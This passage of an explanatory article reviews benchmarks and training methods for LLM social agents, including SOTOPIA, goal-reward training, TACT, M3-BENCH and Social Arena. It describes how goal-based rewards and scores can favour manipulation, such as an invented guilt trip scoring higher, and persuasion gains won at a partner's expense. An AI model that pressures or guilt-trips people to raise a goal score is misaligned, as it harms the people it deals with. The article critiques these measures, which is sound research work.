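| **Secrets** | −10 to 0 | Whether it protected private information and intentions |
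| **Rules** | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke moral rules or laws |
| **Material gain** | −5 to 5 | Whether it gained or lost money or goods |

The full test has 90 scenarios with five pairs of characters each. Fourteen of the scenarios make up a harder subset, SOTOPIA-Hard. Researchers often report a plain average of the seven scores, so a point gained on Goal cancels a point lost on Relationship.

One of the hard scenarios involves persuading someone to go on a weekend trip. In an invented version, Mia wants her friend Leo to come, but he has promised to help his sister move house. Mia tells him he owes her this after everything she did for him last year, and he gives in. The judge might give her 9 for Goal and −3 for Relationship, a total of 6. If she had asked about the move and suggested a trip next month, she might have got 3 for Goal and 2 for Relationship, a total of 5. If the other five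 scores are equal, making Leo feel guilty earns the higher average.

Models have handled the actual scenario more gently. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (Chen, Lin et al., 2026), Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash played the character who makes the invitation. The paper compared ordinary chat with a format where the model sends each remark as a tool call, gets the reply as the tool's result, and keeps its earlier reasoning. The original invitation failed in every format. With the tool format, the models asked about the other character's plans more often and arranged something concrete for later in 22 of 30 conversations, versus 12 of 30 when they reasoned in ordinary chat.

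### Training an agent to reach its goal

Once a benchmark produces a Goal score, developers can train on it. Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, rewarded Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, for single replies. An LLM judge estimates how far the agent has achieved its goal before and after each reply. If the estimate goes from s to s + g, the reward is

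(1 + g ÷ (10 − s)) ÷ 2 for a gain, and (1 + g ÷ s) ÷ 2 for a loss.

Mia's guilt trip would get a very high reward, because the reward depends on how much a reply raises or lowers the estimate. A reply that raises the estimate from 6 to 8 gains half of the four remaining points, so its reward is 0.75. A reply that lowers it from 6 to 3 gets 0.25.

The full method also rewards avoiding harm and following a strategy. Before each reply, the model writes a short strategy, and a judge predicts its outcome. The judge deducts a point or two for each kind of expected harm, including damage to relationships, broken norms and leaked secrets. When several candidate replies have almost the same effect on the goal, the model earns its reward by following the strategy.

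Wang and colleagues also trained a version on the goal reward alone. Both versions started from a model that had already learned to imitate good GPT-4o conversations. The table shows the results on SOTOPIA-Hard. The last column is calculated from the first two, since multiplying the average by seven gives the total of all the scores.

| | Goal | Average of all seven | Change in the other six combined |
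|---|---|---|---|
| **Imitation only** | 7.11 | 3.52 | |
| **Goal reward alone** | 7.23 | 3.50 | −0.3 |
| **Full method** | 7.65 | 3.71 | +0.8 |

With the goal reward alone, the model got slightly better at reaching its goal and slightly worse at everything else combined. The drop is small enough to be noise, but a second comparison suggests the same pattern. Removing the goal reward from the full method barely changed the Relationship score, from 3.40 to 3.39, while removing the reward for the predicted outcome lowered it to 2.96. Much of the model's consideration for relationships therefore seems to have come from the predicted-outcome reward, which explicitly mentioned them. This is weak support for the idea that social skill emerges from pursuing other goals, because the designers supplied the social standard.

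On the full set of scenarios, the complete training raised the model's Goal score from 6.74 to 8.78, above GPT-4o's 8.19. Its average over all seven dimensions also rose, from 3.17 to 3.96, so learning to reach goals doesn't have to make an agent's social behavior worse overall.

Gong and colleagues' method, TACT, trains agents both to achieve their goals and to be brief. It starts from a reply by a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. A larger model proposes a shorter wording and a different strategy, and a simulated partner answers each version. TACT then measures how much more probable the text of the agent's goal has become, given the conversation so far, and favours the proposal with the largest increase per token. An agent could get this credit whether its partner agreed freely or gave in to pressure.

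The table compares TACT with the untrained model and with SDPO, an earlier method that trains on preferred stretches of dialogue. Each cell gives the score on all scenarios, then on the hard ones.

| | Untrained | TACT | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | 4.33 / 3.46 | 5.61 / 4.37 | 5.28 / 3.54 |
| **Relationship** | −0.19 / −0.83 | 0.82 / −0.49 | 1.49 / 0.34 |
| **Knowledge** | 3.71 / 3.41 | 4.17 / 3.66 | 4.30 / 4.09 |
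| **Believability** | 7.80 / 7.73 | 8.36 / 8.14 | 8.46 / 8.20 |
| **Secrets** | −0.44 / −0.47 | −0.28 / −0.20 | −0.19 / −0.11 |
| **Rules** | −0.67 / −1.06 | −0.23 / −0.57 | −0.12 / −0.23 |
| **Material gain** | 0.10 / −0.20 | 0.53 / 0.47 | 0.33 / −0.13 |

TACT improved on the untrained model in every row, but it beat SDPO only on Goal and material gain. On the hard scenarios, where goals conflict most, it still left relationships slightly worse than before the conversation. A developer who looked only at Goal would choose TACT, which also used about a third fewer tokens, but a developer whose agent will deal with the same colleague again might well prefer SDPO.

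Gong and colleagues themselves warn that "Efficient goal pursuit must not be mistaken for socially appropriate behavior", because a measure based on an agent's private goal can miss coercion, ignored boundaries and unreliable commitments.

The problem is easiest to see when one side's gain is the other's loss. In simulated bargaining over second-hand goods, the tool format used by Chen and colleagues raised Qwen3.8-Flash's score as a buyer from 0.51 to 0.73, on a scale where 0 is the midpoint between the two sides' target prices and 1 is the buyer's own target. That improvement came entirely at the seller's expense. The same format also got simulated people to give 12% more to charity. Both are gains in persuasion, and neither score measures whether the other person was glad to have agreed.

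### Looking past the outcome

Newer benchmarks record more than whether the agent reached its goal. *SocialEval* (2025) uses branching scripts in which each path requires particular interpersonal abilities, so researchers can examine the path an agent takes as well as the outcome. The models did worse than people on both. They also tended to choose kind behaviour even when it made them miss the goal, which a Goal score alone would record only as failure.

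*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scored separately what an agent does, thinks and says. Eleven models and 50 people played 24 games, from a single prisoner's dilemma to games with hidden roles. Fixed rules turned the players' moves into an action score, while LLM judges scored their stated reasons and messages. These are the average scores out of 100 for the hardest level, where players hold private information.

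| | Actions | Reasoning | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.1** | 86 | 86 | 84 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 86 | 85 | 87 |
| **GPT-5 Pro** | 82 | 92 | 67 |
| **Gemini 3 Deep Think** | 82 | 90 | 68 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale** | 78 | 94 | 58 |
| **People** | 81 | 78 | 85 |

GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 led overall. The last three models, which reason the longest, scored best for reasoning but among the worst for messages. Xie and colleagues call this "overthink-undercommunicate". It resembles the gap between predicting a partner and adapting to one, since a model can work out what another player wants without telling that player anything useful.

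Some of the gap may come from the scoring. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the reasoning, and an LLM judge may give long, explicit reasoning higher marks whether or not it leads to better decisions. It didn't obviously favour itself, because it gave all three reasoning models higher marks than its own. Saying little can also be sensible. Of the twelve games scored separately, every player's messages scored lowest in Kuhn poker, a card game where helpful conversation is not much use because one player's gain is the other's loss.

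Xie and colleagues also report that people's actions, reasoning and messages are more consistent with each other than the models' are. The averages above don't show this, because people's three scores span 7 points while those of the two leading models span 2 or 3. The claim depends on a separate consistency measure, and it is worth checking before anyone builds on it.

*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses people instead of an LLM as judges. A model reads a scene, such as a successful founder meeting a former colleague whose job is at risk. It writes down what the characters feel, want and know, then gives one reply in character. At least three annotators compare the answers of two anonymous models. The benchmark has 5,702 scenes and 17,676 votes, and annotation cost about $132,000.

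GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max and Doubao Seed 1.8 had the highest ratings of the 15 models, and their ratings were similar. These versions date from November 2025 to January 2026, so the ranking is already old. Annotators complained more about the models' behaviour than about their understanding. Six of the ten most common topics in their comments concerned behaviour, such as failing to calm a conflict or settle a matter. Rankings also changed between settings such as friendship, family and romance, so the model with the best overall rating may be a poor choice for a particular use.

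Human votes still depend on particular people's norms. *Social Arena* told annotators to favour empathy, but not a compromise that makes a character look weak and causes trouble later. It also told them to be wary of empathy for someone who has cheated or stolen, so an agent that comforted a remorseful thief could lose votes.

### Weighing truth against kindness

Researchers can also study social conduct without grading it. In *Using cognitive models to reveal value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy and colleagues (2025) inferred what a model seems to value from its choice of words. They used a theory of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people.

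Suppose a friend has baked a cake that deserves one heart out of three and asks for an opinion. In a simplified form of the theory, the speaker chooses the words with the highest value of

w × ln P(true rating, given the words) + (1 − w) × (average rating the listener infers).

The first part measures how well the words inform a listener who takes them literally, and the second represents how good the friend will feel. The weight w runs from 0, for a speaker who cares only about being kind, to 1, for one who cares only about being informative.

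Suppose "It was bad" leads the listener to assign probability 0.6 to the true rating and to expect 0.7 hearts on average, while "It was good" gives 0.1 and 2.3. The honest answer then scores ln(0.6 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 1.8 higher on information and 1.6 lower on kindness. If the speaker gives information a weight of w and kindness a weight of 1 − w, they prefer the honest answer when 1.8w > 1.6(1 − w), or when w is above about 0.47. Researchers record the words a model picks in many such cases and find the weights that best explain its choices. The full theory includes a third aim, appearing both honest and kind, which helps to explain evasive answers such as "It wasn't terrible".

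The first version of the study reported that reasoning models put more weight on being informative than on being kind. Whether that is a fault depends on the situation. A friend who will enter a cake in a competition tomorrow needs the truth about it, but a friend who baked it for a funeral probably doesn't. A socially sensitive speaker would weigh the two aims differently in these cases, so how the weights change matters more than their size. The models' weights did shift as expected when a prompt specified which aim to put first, but the models may only have been following the instruction. A better test would change only the friend's situation and check whether the weights still shift.

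Reasoning doesn't always make a model less considerate, either. In the SOTOPIA-Hard tests by Chen and colleagues, turning reasoning on in ordinary chat raised Qwen3.8-Flash's Relationship score from 1.85 to 2.14 and lowered DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 2.48 to 2.28.

### Judges, partners and scripts

Most of these scores depend on a language model's judgment. *Social Arena* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max as judges on 152 comparisons, asking each whether one answer was better, both were good or both were poor. The models matched the verdict of human experts in 43% to 45% of cases, while a single human annotator matched it in 84%. With 152 cases, the margin of error for each model is about 8 percentage points, so the differences between the models mean little, but they trail the human annotator by about 40 points.

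That result doesn't discredit every LLM judge. Earlier studies found that GPT-4o's ratings on SOTOPIA agreed well with people's. Goal is probably one of the easier scores to get right, because a transcript usually shows whether Leo agreed to the trip. It is harder to judge whether Mia's tone was acceptable. If judges rate goals more reliably than manners, training on their scores will tend to improve an agent's success more reliably than its manners.

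Some judges also give higher scores than others. Gong and colleagues had three judges score the same TACT conversations, and the average Goal score was 5.6 from DeepSeek-v4-pro, 5.3 from GLM-5.2 and 4.2 from Kimi K2.6. All three ranked TACT above the three other methods in that comparison, so the ranking was more trustworthy than the scores. When Wang, Chong and colleagues made changes as small as an extra space or a different punctuation mark, the same judge's scores for essentially the same conversation varied with a standard deviation of up to about 0.8 points. This noise mostly averages out over hundreds of conversations, but during training it can determine which reply gets the reward.

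Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare. On SOTOPIA-Hard, Qwen3.8-Flash reached a Goal score of 8.66 with the tool format, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B from 2024 got 5.90, and TACT's newer, trained model got 4.37. GPT-4o was both judge and conversation partner in the first two tests, whereas TACT's model faced a small Qwen partner and a stricter judge. A reader who ignored these differences would conclude that training had made a newer model worse than an older one.

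A simulated partner is also easier to mistreat than a real one, because the conversation ends after at most 20 turns and the partner never comes back. The Relationship score is the judge's estimate of damage that nobody will feel. In real life, Leo might stop answering Mia's messages, and she would learn something from that.

The goals are scripted too. Wang, Chong and colleagues prompted the agent to try its best to achieve its character's goal. An agent that dropped the invitation once it heard about Leo's sister would disobey that prompt, and its Goal score would fall. A high score may therefore show mainly that the agent follows instructions, as in games whose prompts tell the agent to maximise its points.

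None of these studies shows that a high score predicts good conduct with people. The 50 people in M3-BENCH provided a comparison for the models' scores, and the annotators in *Social Arena* judged conversations they took no part in. Gong and colleagues say that simulated results give no assurance about deployment. A direct check would have people bargain or plan with several models over a few weeks, then ask which ones they would deal with again and see whether the benchmark had ranked those models highest.

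### When the incentives never change on their own

Even a perfect judge could score only the situations it was shown. Unlike the crossed design, none of these benchmarks changes the incentives while keeping the social setting the same.

| | What it observes | What changes while the rest stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **SOTOPIA** | Whole conversations | The pair of characters |
| **M3-BENCH** | Moves, reasons and messages | Whether the players can talk |
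| ***Social Arena*** | One reply and the thinking behind it | Nothing |

The design of *Social Arena* comes close to testing sensitivity to social context. It combines six features of a situation, including the type of relationship and whether one side's gain is the other's loss, into 600 templates that cover every combination. But a model then wrote a new story for each scene using random keywords, so two scenes with different incentives also differ in characters, plot and tone. The votes also compare two models in the same scene, so they can't show whether either model would have acted differently in another. M3-BENCH covers many incentive structures, but it changes the rules of the game along with them. SODE comes closer to isolating the effect of context by comparing recorded and anonymous choices.

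Existing scenarios would be easy to adapt. In another part of SOTOPIA-Hard, a buyer wants a tile for about $14. Chen and colleagues found that with the tool format, the buyers who opened below that price all raised their offers and settled at $14.50 to $16, with Goal scores of about 8. Such a buyer may haggle to save money, or because buyers in stories haggle. A second version could keep the same seller and tile but tell the buyer that an employer will refund the full price, so the buyer would have no reason of its own to push the price down. In the third and fourth versions, the seller would be a friend who is short of money, and only one of the two would include the refund.

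A buyer that follows a script would bargain equally hard in all four versions. One that responds only to its own costs would stop bargaining hard when the employer pays, whoever the seller is. A socially sensitive buyer would also go easier on the friend when spending its own money. All three could earn the same Goal score in the original scenario.
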